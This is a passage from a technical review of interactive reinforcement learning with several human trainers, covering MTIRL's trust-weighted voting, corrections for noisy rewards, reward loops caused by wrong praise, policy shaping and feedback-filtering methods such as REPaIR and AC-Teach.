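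The size of each update also limits the damage. No single verdict can add more than one unit to a record, so a trainer with a long record has little to lose. A wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.6 takes 0.115 off a newcomer's estimate, but lowers an estimate of 0.9 that rests on 18 units only to 0.87. A long record makes the estimate slow to change in either direction, however. The counts never fade, so a trainer who becomes tired after 100 units of good evidence keeps a high estimate for a long time. (The 2021 system of Yamagata and colleagues gradually discounts old evidence for this reason.)

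None of this helps if the majority is usually wrong. In the earlier group of three trainers with an accuracy of 0.2 and two with 0.9, the inaccurate trainers side with the majority on 74% of moves and the accurate ones on only 50%, so the system learns to trust the inaccurate trainers more. Guo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that more than half the trainers are better than chance, but that doesn't guarantee that the majority is usually right. Three trainers with an accuracy of 0.55 and two with 0.1 meet this condition, yet their majority is right only about 25% of the time.

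The MADDM experiments show how serious the problem can be. When the advisers' average accuracy was low, a majority vote of three randomly chosen advisers did better than MADDM and both of its more elaborate rivals. Guo and colleagues explain that malicious advisers can win a system's trust early and then sabotage its later decisions. MADDM is probably more exposed to this than MTIRL because it also uses its trust estimates to choose which advisers to ask, whereas MTIRL can use feedback from every trainer.

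Guo and colleagues addressed this by consulting all 30 advisers on the first few decisions, since by the jury theorem the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. They tested the change in two environments. In the one with lower stakes, it raised MADDM's average utility (gains minus losses and fees) from 5.19 to 7.09 and made the results less variable. It did worse than the standard method when the advisers' average accuracy was high, because the extra fees then brought little benefit. They also mention three remedies that they ruled out for their own setting: including some decisions with known answers, starting with several advisers known to be accurate, and using prior information about the advisers.

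### Agreement earns too much credit

The confidence value has a weakness when only one trainer answers. That answer always gets a share of 1 in the weighted vote, so the confidence is also 1, and the trainer's estimate rises for agreeing with a verdict that the trainer alone decided. A newcomer's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after one such answer and to 0.74 after a second, even if the answers are random.

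MTIRL also assigns a confidence of 1 when several new trainers all agree. But if five trainers each have an accuracy of 0.6, the probability that their unanimous verdict is right is 88%. MTIRL's confidence in unanimous verdicts is therefore highest when it has the least data on the trainers, because the Bayes calculation later lowers the value below 1.

The update rule also exaggerates by leaving out equal amounts from the right and wrong counts. In the example with 18 units, "good" had a probability of 0.676, so EM would credit the best trainer with 0.676 of a right answer and 0.324 of a wrong one. MTIRL leaves out 0.324 from each, adding 0.352 to the right count and nothing to the wrong count.

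The effect of that omission accumulates over many verdicts. Suppose a trainer agrees with 36 verdicts, each with a 0.75 probability of being correct. The trainer has probably been right about 27 times. With the usual two extra answers, one right and one wrong, EM would estimate the trainer's accuracy at 28/38, or 0.74. MTIRL adds half a unit for each verdict, giving 18 units in favour and none against, and estimates the accuracy at 19/20, or 0.95. The trainer's log-odds weight is then 2.9 instead of 1.0. If a trainer keeps disagreeing with such verdicts, MTIRL's estimate is too low for the same reason.

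If all the estimates are too extreme but in the right order, many verdicts will stay the same. But their confidence values will be too high, and MTIRL also uses those values to decide when to ask the trainers again.

### A thousand questions

Guo and colleagues tested the voting and trust models separately from any learning agent. A program had to answer 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions in sequence, with help from 50 simulated trainers. Each trainer answered a given question with a probability of 10%, so a question received five answers on average and a trainer answered about 100 questions. (By chance, about 29 questions in each run would have received only one answer, and about five would have received none.)

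The researchers varied the trainers' average accuracy from 0.51 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the standard deviation of their accuracies from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They ran each of the 300 combinations 100 times, comparing MTIRL's blend with a majority vote, the weighted vote alone and the Bayes calculation alone.

The blend was the most accurate method in almost all settings. Its advantage over the voting methods grew with the spread, as the theory predicts, because knowing whom to trust helps more when trainers differ more. At spreads above 0.2, both the blend and the Bayes calculation beat the voting methods on average. The blend's results also varied less from run to run than those of the Bayes calculation alone.

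The exception came at a spread of zero, where all trainers were equally accurate. When that accuracy was below 0.75, the two voting methods did slightly better than the blend. A majority vote is already the best rule for equally accurate trainers, so any differences in the trust model's estimates for them are noise. Guo and colleagues reasonably consider such a group unlikely in practice, although a carefully selected and trained panel might come close.

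Comparing the blend with three other methods in 300 settings took 900 statistical tests. In 487 of them (54%), the difference was significant at p < 0.0083, whereas chance alone would produce only seven or eight such results. Some of the other tests were unlikely to show a significant difference, because every method is nearly perfect when the trainers are. But the count combines easy and hard settings and all three comparison methods, and it doesn't show how large the differences were.

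The results for wide spreads also need some caution. Accuracies must lie between 0 and 1, so a group with an average of 0.9 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.3. The larger figures must describe the bell curve from which the program drew the accuracies, before it set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If so, at an average of 0.75 and a spread of 0.5, about 31% of the trainers were always right and 7% were always wrong. Perfect trainers never contradict one another, so they are unusually easy to identify. The blend therefore had its largest advantage with groups that few real projects could recruit.

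### What the experiment left out

All the trainers were simulated. Each had a fixed accuracy, unaffected by fatigue, changing standards or the difficulty of the question. Such an experiment can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well those assumptions describe human trainers.

The trainers' errors were also independent, and MTIRL cannot correct for trainers who err together. Suppose three of five trainers always vote alike and are right 60% of the time, while the other two judge independently and are right 80% of the time. The three outvote the two on the first move and gain evidence from every verdict they decide. The other two gain evidence only when they agree with the three, so they can never build up a better record, and the three decide every verdict. The trust estimates for the three approach 1, but the verdicts stay 60% accurate, below the 80% that either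 independent trainer would achieve alone.

The comparison tested MTIRL against simpler rules, two of which were its own components. Blending those components worked better than using either alone. The comparison notably omitted the Dawid–Skene method, which can reassess early votes using later ones, so the results don't establish whether that method would have done as well as MTIRL or better with the same votes.

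The MADDM experiment comes closer to that comparison. Its 30 simulated advisers charged fees, and the system kept adding advisers while the expected benefit of another opinion exceeded its price. The two main methods it was compared with both merged the answers with EM. One always consulted five advisers, and the other spent up to 10% of the value at stake in each decision. MADDM had the highest average utility in both environments. It scored 5.19 against 3.76 and 2.85 in one, and 42.69 against 30.89 and 35.46 in the other, where decisions were worth more.

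These figures don't measure the effect of the voting rule alone, because the systems also chose different advisers and different numbers of them. MADDM's trust model also differs from MTIRL's. After each decision, MADDM goes back over all past answers and repeats the update until the estimates settle, which Guo and colleagues compare to EM. The published procedure doesn't reset the evidence counts before each pass. If the program didn't either, it would count the same votes repeatedly, and the uncertainty would shrink without any new information.

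### Was MTIRL the first?

Guo and colleagues presented MTIRL at a conference in Valencia in November 2022. They claimed it was the first system of its kind, which looks overstated given Cobot. They distinguished MTIRL from earlier systems that had several trainers but consulted only one at a time, and from one that used the environment's rewards to help filter out bad advice.

Yamagata and colleagues' 2021 system is a stronger counterexample than Cobot because it also estimates each trainer's accuracy. The MTIRL paper doesn't cite it.

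A narrower claim may well hold. Unlike the 2021 system, MTIRL turns the votes into a reward and estimates trainers' reliability only by comparing them with one another, so it can start before the environment has given any reward. It also stores its decisions and reviews the doubtful ones. MADDM uses the same voting rule without a learning agent, which shows that the rule can be reused. It is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same three researchers as MTIRL.

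## What an error in the combined label does to learning

Even a good voting rule produces some wrong labels. If five trainers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is wrong on about one move in six. The harm to learning depends heavily on whether the same error recurs every time the agent repeats the move.

When trainers give new feedback at every visit, the system makes *fresh errors*. It may wrongly punish a good move today and reward it tomorrow. If the system instead saves each verdict and reuses it, it makes *stored errors*, which stay the same at every visit.

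### Fresh errors shrink the reward

Suppose "good" pays +1, "bad" pays −1, and each fresh verdict is wrong with probability e, whatever the move. The average reward for a good move is then

(1 − e)(+1) + e(−1) = 1 − 2e

and the average for a bad move is −(1 − 2e). With one trainer at 0.7, the averages are +0.4 and −0.4. With the majority of five, which is right 83.7% of the time, they are about +0.67 and −0.67.

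Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. In the earlier example, walking three steps to the goal was worth 2.71, and stepping forward and back forever was worth 0.53 if the trainer punished every backward step. With one trainer whose accuracy is 0.7, these values become 1.08 and 0.21, so walking to the goal is still worth more. But if e is above one half, the multiplier is negative and the agent learns to prefer bad moves.

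The agent does need more experience when labels are noisy. With one trainer who is right with probability 0.7, a good move's average reward is two standard errors above zero after about 21 visits. With the majority vote of five such trainers, it takes about five visits, or roughly 25 votes. If trainers' errors are drawn anew on each visit, pooling therefore reduces the number of visits the agent needs but not the number of votes the trainers give.

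The agent must also average over enough visits. With the step size of 0.5 used in the earlier SARSA example, the latest reward makes up half of the new estimate. For the final move into the goal, which has no later rewards, the estimate has the same sign as the latest verdict. With one trainer who is right with probability 0.7, that sign is wrong 30% of the time, however long the agent trains. A smaller step size fixes this but makes learning slower.

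### When errors favour one answer

Let e₊ be the probability that the system calls a good move "bad", and e₋ the probability that it calls a bad move "good". A true reward r of +1 or −1 then becomes, on average,

(1 − e₊ − e₋) r + (e₋ − e₊)

The first part shrinks the reward as before, but the second adds a constant to every step. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) say that multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true if the task never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. On the grid, though, the agent can collect the constant more often by staying away from the goal.

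The generous trainer from the earlier examples approves 95% of good moves and 40% of bad ones, so good moves earn 0.9 on average and bad moves −0.2. Walking three steps to the goal is now worth 2.44, but stepping forward and back forever is worth

(0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 3.79

The agent earns more reward by pacing in front of the goal than by reaching it, even though this trainer judges both kinds of move more accurately than chance.

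Errors that depend on the agent's location cause a different problem. If a cliff looks like floor and trainers are right only 30% of the time about the moves beside it, a good move there earns −0.4 on average. Asking the trainers again gives the agent more evidence that the good move is bad.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the system knows both error rates, it can choose payments that cancel the distortion. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace the usual rewards r₊ and r₋ with

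after "good": [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

after "bad": [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

These formulas solve two equations that set the average reward to r₊ for a good move and r₋ for a bad one. For the generous trainer, the reward is 1.18 for a "good" label and −2.45 for a "bad" one. A good move then averages 0.95 × 1.18 − 0.05 × 2.45 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.4 × 1.18 − 0.6 × 2.45 = −1. Pacing in front of the goal is again worth only 0.53.

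Wang and colleagues prove that an agent trained on these corrected rewards eventually learns the correct action values. Their proof uses Q-learning, which is like SARSA but updates each entry from the best next action instead of the one the agent takes. Because the corrected reward equals the true reward on average, the average update is the same as with perfect feedback. The remaining noise is bounded and averages zero, so a standard theorem guarantees convergence if the step sizes shrink neither too quickly nor too slowly. For example, a step size of 1/n on the nth visit to an entry meets this condition, but a constant step size of 0.5 doesn't because it never shrinks.

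The price is larger swings in the reward. With one trainer at 0.7, the payments become +2.5 and −2.5. The proven upper limit on the number of samples grows in proportion to

1 / (1 − e₊ − e₋)²

which is 6.25 for this trainer, 2.2 for the majority of five and 25 for one trainer at 0.6. As the two error rates approach a sum of 1, the verdicts stop carrying information and the correction breaks down.

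The correction also doesn't change the best policy when errors are symmetric and the rewards are +1 and −1. It multiplies every reward by the same number, which increases the signal and the noise by the same factor. It is useful when the trainers favour one answer, or when the true rewards aren't balanced around zero.

CartPole, one of the test tasks, is an example of the second case. The agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 200 steps and earns +1 for each step. Wang and colleagues randomly changed some of these rewards to −1. When they changed 10% of them, SARSA scored 165 without the correction and 174 with it. When they changed 70%, the scores were 13 and 151, respectively, because the uncorrected reward then averages −0.4 per step and an agent gains by dropping the pole early.

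Those corrected scores were obtained with the true error rates. To estimate the rates, Wang and colleagues take the most frequent reward for each state and action as the true one, then count how often the others appear. At the 70% level, SARSA scored 174 with these estimates, even better than with the true rates. This is surprising, because when most rewards are wrong, the most frequent reward should be wrong too.

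With a 30% error rate, the estimated correction raised the average score across five Atari games by 81%. About 70% of that gain came from *Carnival*, and the score in *Seaquest* fell from 409 to 262. The researchers trained only three agents for each game and setting, so the results for individual games are uncertain.

Chen and colleagues point out that this correction is based only on the observed reward, not the move that earned it, so it can't use what similar moves have in common. They train a neural network to predict how likely each possible reward is for a given move, and use the most likely one to correct the agent's reward. On four simulated robot tasks, their method scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

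Their hardest settings replaced 70% of the rewards with wrong ones spread over several levels. With six levels, the true reward still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one only 14%, so the most likely reward is the right one. With only "good" and "bad", every error produces the same wrong label, so this method would fail at any error rate above one half.

Neither method can detect an error in a saved label. A system that reuses the label produces perfectly consistent rewards, so a method that estimates errors from inconsistency will give an error rate of zero.

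### Stored errors do not average out

Suppose the agent's route depends on ten stored labels, and a mistake in any of them sends it the wrong way. If the labels are independent, the chance that all ten are right is the accuracy of a single label raised to the tenth power.

| Source of the label | Accuracy of each label | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer at 0.7 | 0.70 | 3% |
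| Majority of five at 0.7 | 0.837 | 17% |
| Majority of 31 at 0.7 | 0.99 | about 90% |

Five trainers are much better than one, but the agent still fails five times out of six. More visits to each move don't help, because the verdicts are stored and every visit repeats the first answer. If a single trainer who is right with probability 0.7 gave a fresh verdict on each visit, a hundred visits to each move would almost certainly give all ten averages the right sign.

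A wrong label doesn't always change what the agent learns to do, though. Suppose the only way to the goal leads through a gap between two cliffs, three steps from the end, and the system has wrongly stored "bad" for the step into the gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, going through is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. Pacing back and forth on the near side, starting with a step back, is worth about −0.53. The agent therefore learns to go through the gap despite the wrong punishment, once it has explored far enough to find the praise beyond it.

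A wrong "good" is more dangerous than a wrong "bad". A cell with one best move has three other moves that the system could wrongly approve. At an accuracy of 83.7%, it approves at least one of them in about 41% of such cells.

### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose the agent is three steps from the goal, every forward step correctly earns +1, and the system has stored one wrong "good", for the step back from the second cell to the first. Walking to the goal is still worth 2.71, but stepping forward and back between the first two cells now earns +1 every time:

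1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

A single wrong label has made the loop almost four times as valuable as the goal. Moving the start further away doesn't help, because a finite route of approved steps is always worth less than 10. An agent that finds the loop is not failing to learn, since the loop really is the best way to maximise the reward it receives. (Guo and colleagues saw agents fall into loops of this kind in their grid experiment.)

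If the system stores the combined label, the agent earns the wrong +1 every time it repeats the backward step. Getting a new label each time would usually give that step −1, and the agent would no longer benefit from the loop.

An extra reward for reaching the goal could outweigh the loop, but at a discount factor of 0.9 it would have to be more than 9, however far away the agent starts. A typical sparse reward of 1 is much too small, and MTIRL's experiment had no such reward.

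### Changing the rewards

One remedy is to give no reward for approved steps. If "good" gives a reward of 0 and "bad" gives −1, the loop and the route to the goal both have a total reward of 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer the loop, but also no reason to leave it.

A small negative reward for each approved step breaks the tie. If "good" gives −0.1, walking to the goal has a total reward of −0.271, while staying in the loop has a total of −1. But now every step has a negative reward, so the agent may gain by ending the episode early. Suppose there is a cliff beside the first of the three steps, and the system has wrongly stored "bad" for that step. The total for the correct route is now −1 − 0.09 − 0.081 = −1.171. Jumping off the cliff earns one correct "bad" and ends the episode with a total of −1, so the agent will jump. With rewards of +1 and −1, the same route would be worth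 0.71 and the cliff −1, so the agent would walk to the goal.

Mostly positive rewards therefore encourage the agent to stay alive without finishing the task, while mostly negative rewards encourage it to end the episode any way it can, including by dying. Which problem matters more depends on whether the task has an easy way to fail.

### Shortening the horizon

Another remedy is to lower the discount factor. At 0.5, the loop is worth 2 and the three-step route 1.75, so the gap is smaller but remains. The loop's advantage disappears only at 0. In the second cell, the agent then values the two approved moves, one forward and one back, equally. If it breaks ties at random, it soon leaves the loop.

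A short horizon keeps each error in the cell where it occurred, but it also prevents the agent from using later rewards to overcome a wrong punishment. At the gap between the cliffs, where the correct step and the alternatives are all labeled "bad", the agent can't take account of the praise further on. A long horizon makes wrong praise more harmful and wrong criticism less harmful.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) explored these choices in six experiments, four of them new studies with human trainers. They distinguished how well an agent maximises its reward from how well it does what the trainer wants. The loop is an extreme case, in which the agent maximises its reward perfectly but completely fails to do what the trainer wants.

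They found that people tend to give more positive than negative reward, and that this causes the same problem, which they call "positive circuits", in tasks that end at a goal. As with the generous trainer, the problem arises whenever a round trip earns more praise than criticism, even if no single label is wrong in the way described above. They recommend a short horizon for such tasks.

Earlier projects also seem to have discounted future rewards heavily, without explaining why. Knox and Stone note that programmers who write the rewards themselves rarely use discount factors below 0.9, but that most projects with human rewards had used values between 0 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

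### Letting the task continue after the goal

Knox and Stone also tried a *continuing* task, in which the agent returns to a starting position after reaching the goal instead of ending the episode. The agent can then keep receiving praise, and these later rewards still count towards the value of its earlier actions.

Suppose the agent on the grid reappears three steps from the goal each time it arrives. Walking to the goal repeatedly earns +1 at every step, which is worth 10, the same as the loop. Any extra reward at the goal, however small, then makes walking to the goal better than looping. When the task ended at the goal, the extra reward had to be more than 9.

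Knox and Stone report that this change reduced the problems caused by positive reward and sometimes removed them. It also let agents learn successfully from human reward with a long horizon, which they describe as a first. Their algorithm, *VI-TAMER*, predicts the trainer's rewards as TAMER does, but uses those predictions to plan ahead. They argue that an agent that plans ahead learns the overall task better, because a trainer can then convey the goal as well as the individual steps.

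These successes came with an algorithm that updates the values of all states together. When Knox and Stone instead updated states near the agent more often than distant ones, positive reward caused problems even in continuing tasks. An agent can then learn the value of a nearby loop long before it learns the value of a distant goal. This seriously limits a system like MTIRL, because SARSA updates only the moves the agent has just made.

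### Using feedback to change the policy

All these remedies treat "good" as a reward. But in MTIRL, trainers judge whether a move was the best one available. Their answers are about the policy, and there is no obvious reason to add them up over time as if they were rewards. *Policy shaping* instead uses the feedback to change the agent's action probabilities directly.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, do this for a single trainer with *Advise*, the algorithm that Yamagata and colleagues later extended. For each state s and action a, Advise counts how often the trainer has said "right" and subtracts how often the trainer has said "wrong". If Δ(s, a) is the difference and p is the trainer's accuracy, the feedback alone gives each action a probability proportional to

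π_F(s, a) = p^Δ(s, a) × (1 − p)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

Dividing by a factor that all the actions share leaves [p/(1 − p)]^Δ(s, a). This is the log-odds rule again, with each net "right" multiplying an action's odds by p/(1 − p). Advise then multiplies the result by π_R(s, a), the probability that the agent's own learning assigns to the action:

π(s, a) ∝ π_F(s, a) × π_R(s, a)

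For example, a trainer with an accuracy of 0.8 has approved "up" twice, disapproved "left" once, and given no feedback on "right" or "down". Each net approval multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 4.

| Action | Net feedback | Feedback factor | Agent's own probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +2 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
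| Left | −1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The agent had preferred to go right, but the feedback is strong enough to make "up" the most likely choice. If the agent had no preference of its own, it would go up 88% of the time.

In the loop example, suppose the trainer has approved both the forward and the backward step from the second cell once, and the agent has no preference of its own. Under Advise, the agent then takes each of these steps with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The wrong label slows the agent down a little, but it soon gets past that cell because praise doesn't accumulate.

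### Reward shaping or policy shaping?

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with methods that convert feedback into rewards or values. They found that Advise did better in some situations, and they report that it works well with infrequent or inconsistent feedback. A reviewer of *Policy Shaping* thought the paper's strongest point was that Advise is simple and has fewer settings to tune.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), summarising the wider evidence in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, say that policy shaping has generally done better than *reward shaping*, which adds feedback to the environment's reward. They say this is because policy shaping leaves the reward function unchanged and so avoids convergence problems. The loop is an example of what can go wrong when feedback changes the reward.

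But the evidence is less direct for a pool of human trainers. Griffith and colleagues used a simulated trainer with a set accuracy, which is the kind of trainer the formula assumes. Advise also needs that accuracy as an input, though the extension by Yamagata and colleagues removes this requirement.

Policy shaping also doesn't protect the agent from every stored error. If the trainer has mistakenly called the best move "wrong" three times, Advise divides its odds by 64. Even if the agent has learned from its own experience to choose that move 97% of the time, the combined policy will choose it only about 34% of the time. A system that stores verdicts must count each one only once. If it adds the same saved "wrong" to the total at every visit, the agent will become more certain each time of an error that rests on a single answer.

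Another disadvantage is that Advise does not carry feedback from one cell to another. If a trainer praises a step near the goal, a reward-based agent with a long horizon also learns that the cells leading to that step are promising. Advise changes only the probabilities in the cell where the trainer gave the feedback. In other cells the agent depends on its own learning, which cannot guide it until the environment gives a reward. This matters less in MTIRL, because its trainers judge every move the first time the agent makes it.

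Najar and colleagues predict that COACH, the algorithm described earlier, will also have difficulty undoing mistakes, because it will respond weakly to criticism once the agent is nearly certain of an action. In a common type of policy, a "bad" lowers the agent's preference for an action in proportion to 1 − π(s, a), where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing that action. This factor is 0.5 when the probability is 0.5, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. A trainer who notices a mistake late would then have to repeat the correction many times. Najar and colleagues' own method avoids this factor, but they did not compare it with COACH.

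(Some researchers use "policy shaping" for something else. In the work of Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, the trainer proposes the agent's next action instead of judging the last one. They warn that several mistakes in a row can make training slower.)

On balance, policy shaping looks safer for answers to the question "was this the best move?", especially when the system stores them and the task ends at the goal. It could also make better use of the combined vote. MTIRL gives the same positive reward whether the estimated probability that a move is good is 51% or 99%. A version based on Advise could multiply the move's odds by 1.04 in the first case and by 99 in the second, so an uncertain label would have almost no effect. But this would require trustworthy probabilities, and MTIRL's are often too extreme.

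## Filtering, reversing and reviewing bad feedback

Changing the rewards or the discount factor can limit the harm from a wrong label but doesn't correct it. To correct the label, a system has to identify doubtful feedback and then discard it, give it less weight, reverse it, or ask again.

### What each response requires

Discarding feedback makes sense if it is no more accurate than chance. Giving it less weight requires an estimate of how much more accurate than chance it is. Reversing it requires evidence that the trainer is wrong more often than right and will continue to be. Asking again requires an available trainer and some chance that the new answer will differ from the old one, but it doesn't require knowing who was wrong.

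Reversing the votes of a trainer who is usually wrong can make the combined feedback much more accurate. Suppose three trainers with accuracies of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2 judge a move. Their majority is right 57.4% of the time. If the system discards the third trainer's votes and tosses a coin when the other two disagree, it is right 70% of the time. If it reverses the third trainer's votes, the majority is right 82.6% of the time. But a mistaken reversal can lower accuracy by as much as a correct one raises it. If the third trainer's accuracy is actually 0.8, reversing those votes reduces the majority's accuracy to 57.4%, while discarding them still gives 70%.

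Log-odds weights already ignore, discount or reverse a trainer's votes according to the trainer's accuracy, but each trainer's weight applies equally to all of their votes. A trainer with an accuracy of 0.7 is wrong on three moves in ten, and the weight doesn't show which ones. Finding the mistakes takes more information about each move, such as further votes or what happened afterwards.

### How MTIRL reviews a stored label

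MTIRL stores the individual votes for each state and action, not just the verdict, so it can recompute the verdict later.

When the agent repeats a move, the system recalculates P(good) and P(bad) from the stored votes, using its latest trust estimates. This gives a new verdict and a new confidence value i′, the gap between the two probabilities. The system then asks the trainers again with probability

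P(ask again) = 1 − i′

If it doesn't ask for more votes, the agent receives the reward for the new verdict. If it does, it computes the verdict from all the votes, old and new.

In the earlier example, five new trainers judged a good move, and the system labelled it "bad" because four of them said so. Suppose it has since gathered 18 units of evidence on each trainer, and its estimates now match their true accuracies. The same five votes now give "good" a probability of 0.676, so the agent gets the right reward even without more answers. The confidence is only 0.352, so the system still has a 65% chance of asking again.

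Because P(good) and P(bad) add up to 1, the chance of asking again is always twice the calculated probability that the verdict is wrong. The table applies this to five trainers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, assuming that the system has the correct accuracy and a long record for each trainer.

| Vote | How often it occurs | Share of these verdicts that are wrong | Chance of asking again at the next visit |
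|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 7% | 15% |
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 1.4% | 3% |

At the agent's next visit, the system would ask again about 51% of its wrong labels and 29% of its right ones. It can also ask at every later visit, which helps against loops. An agent moving back and forth between two cells repeats the wrongly praised step about 100 times in a 200-move episode. Even if that praise came from a 4-to-1 vote, the system has a 96% chance of asking about it again within 20 repetitions.

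The rule depends on a realistic confidence value, and MTIRL's is often too high. When five new trainers split four to one, the confidence is 0.6, which would give a 40% chance of review. But the same vote also changes the trust estimates, and recomputing the confidence with the new estimates lowers the chance to 25%, although the system has no new information about the move. If five new trainers all agree, the chance of review at the next visit is only 2%, when it should be 23% if their true accuracy is 0.6.

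### The grid experiment

Guo and colleagues tested the review on the 10-by-10 board with five simulated trainers who answered every question. They varied the trainers' mean accuracy from 0.51 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ran each setting 100 times. The SARSA agent had up to 500 episodes of at most 200 moves each. With perfect feedback, it needed about 150 episodes.

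An experiment compared MTIRL with a version that asked about each move once and never reviewed the answer, and with a version that asked after every move. When the trainers' mean accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.9, MTIRL learned policies closer to optimal than either alternative. Outside this range the three performed about equally well, presumably because very poor trainers provide too little information and very good ones leave few errors to correct.

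Of the 100 statistical tests comparing MTIRL with the two alternatives, 38 showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Seventy-two of the tests covered the range from 0.55 to 0.9. Even if all 38 significant results were among those 72, nearly half of them were inconclusive.

Asking for feedback after every move took about ten times as many queries as either of the other methods, while reviewing took only slightly more than never reviewing. When mean accuracy was below 0.8, training without review took almost twice as many steps as MTIRL because wrong labels trapped the agent in loops. Asking after every move took the fewest steps because a new answer soon broke the loop.

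Guo and colleagues also compared MTIRL with learning from a single trainer. At a mean accuracy of 0.7, MTIRL's agent came about 90% of the way to the best solution, and the single-trainer agent about 70%.

### Why asking every time did not win

Ten times as many answers did not produce a better policy. Guo and colleagues explain that repeated asking can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, so the feedback never becomes more accurate. With five trainers who are each right 70% of the time, the verdict is right 83.7% of the time on both the first visit and the hundredth. MTIRL instead pools the votes across visits. If the trainers err independently each time, a majority of the ten votes from two visits is right 90.1% of the time (with a coin toss for ties), and a majority of the 15 votes from three visits is right 95% of the time.

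Suppose the trainers correctly approve a move by four votes to one, but on a later visit they reject it by three to two. An agent that uses only the latest verdict receives a punishment. Pooling both votes gives six to four in favour, so the label stays "good".

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing when to ask, because the version that asked every time also didn't use earlier votes. A version that asked every time and pooled the answers should have had the most accurate labels, but it would have needed much more feedback. A smaller step size could also have helped. The result seems to support keeping old votes at least as much as asking selectively.

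Pooling also benefits from the simulated trainers making independent errors each time they answer, whereas a person may repeat the same mistake. Suppose five trainers, each correct with probability 0.7, reach a wrong verdict by four to one and then all repeat their votes when asked again. If the system counts every answer, it now has eight votes against two, and the chance of another review falls from 15% to about 1%. Asking different people would be safer, but this experiment had no other trainers.

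A simpler alternative is to let stored feedback expire. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) stores the actions a trainer recommends and reuses them in similar situations. The probability of reuse starts at 80% and falls by 5% with each step. The method was tested on CartPole with simulated trainers. With a trainer who was 95% accurate and gave advice on 47% of steps, the agent that reused advice learned about 100 episodes sooner than one that used it only once. With a trainer who was right less than half the time, both agents did worse than an agent without a trainer. Expiry doesn't require estimating the trainer's accuracy, but it removes right and wrong advice at the same rate.

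### Checking feedback against the outcome

Some filters compare feedback with the environment's rewards. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, introduce *REPaIR*, which keeps, discards or reverses each judgement according to how well the agent's episodes turned out. For each state, action and judgement, it remembers the highest total reward of any episode in which they occurred. If this total is R, and the lowest and highest such totals on record are L and H, then

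trust in "good" = (R − L) / (H − L)

trust in "bad" = 1 − (R − L) / (H − L)

REPaIR keeps judgements whose trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses those at or below a lower threshold, and discards the rest.

In the main test, a simulated agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It gained 100 for ending correctly, lost 10 for ending incorrectly and lost 1 for any other action, so a perfect episode earned 94. Suppose the lowest total on record is −106 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85, the values the researchers used with one of their algorithms. If an action's best episode earned 74, the fraction is (74 + 106)/(94 + 106) = 0.9, so REPaIR keeps a "good" and discards a "bad". If the action's best episode earned −98, the fraction is 0.04, so REPaIR reverses a "good" and keeps a "bad".

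This method can correct the feedback of a trainer who makes the same mistake every time, whereas asking that trainer again would only repeat the mistake. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a person who gives bad feedback near the limits of a robot's joints because they don't understand those limits. REPaIR also works with only one trainer.

The researchers varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with the environment's rewards. REPaIR matched or improved the expected performance of policy shaping at all six levels, and of each TAMER method at five of the six. The researchers assumed that nobody knows the feedback's quality in advance, so they ran the original algorithms with a range of trust settings. An original algorithm with the right setting could still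 have done better than REPaIR.

The formula uses total reward, which is good at exposing feedback that leads to disaster but much less useful for judging small mistakes. If the agent puts an object in the wrong bin and takes it out again, it can still finish with 92 points. The fraction is then 0.99, so a correct "bad" for the wasted action has a trust of only 0.01. With the thresholds above, REPaIR would reverse it to "good".

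*AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) instead uses learned action values to filter teachers' suggestions. The teachers are programs that propose actions rather than judge them. A teacher may be useful in only part of the task, and the whole group may be unable to complete it. Teachers can also contradict each other. On the grid, one might lead the agent round a cliff to the left and another to the right, so an agent that kept switching between them would make no progress.

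At each step, the agent and all the teachers propose an action. A neural network called the *critic* estimates each proposal's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system then uses *Thompson sampling*: it draws one possible value for each proposal from the critic's estimates and favours the highest. Suppose one proposal has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the draws are independent and follow bell curves, the second wins about a third of the time, so the agent continues to explore it. To avoid constant switching, the agent follows one source until it is confident that another would be better.

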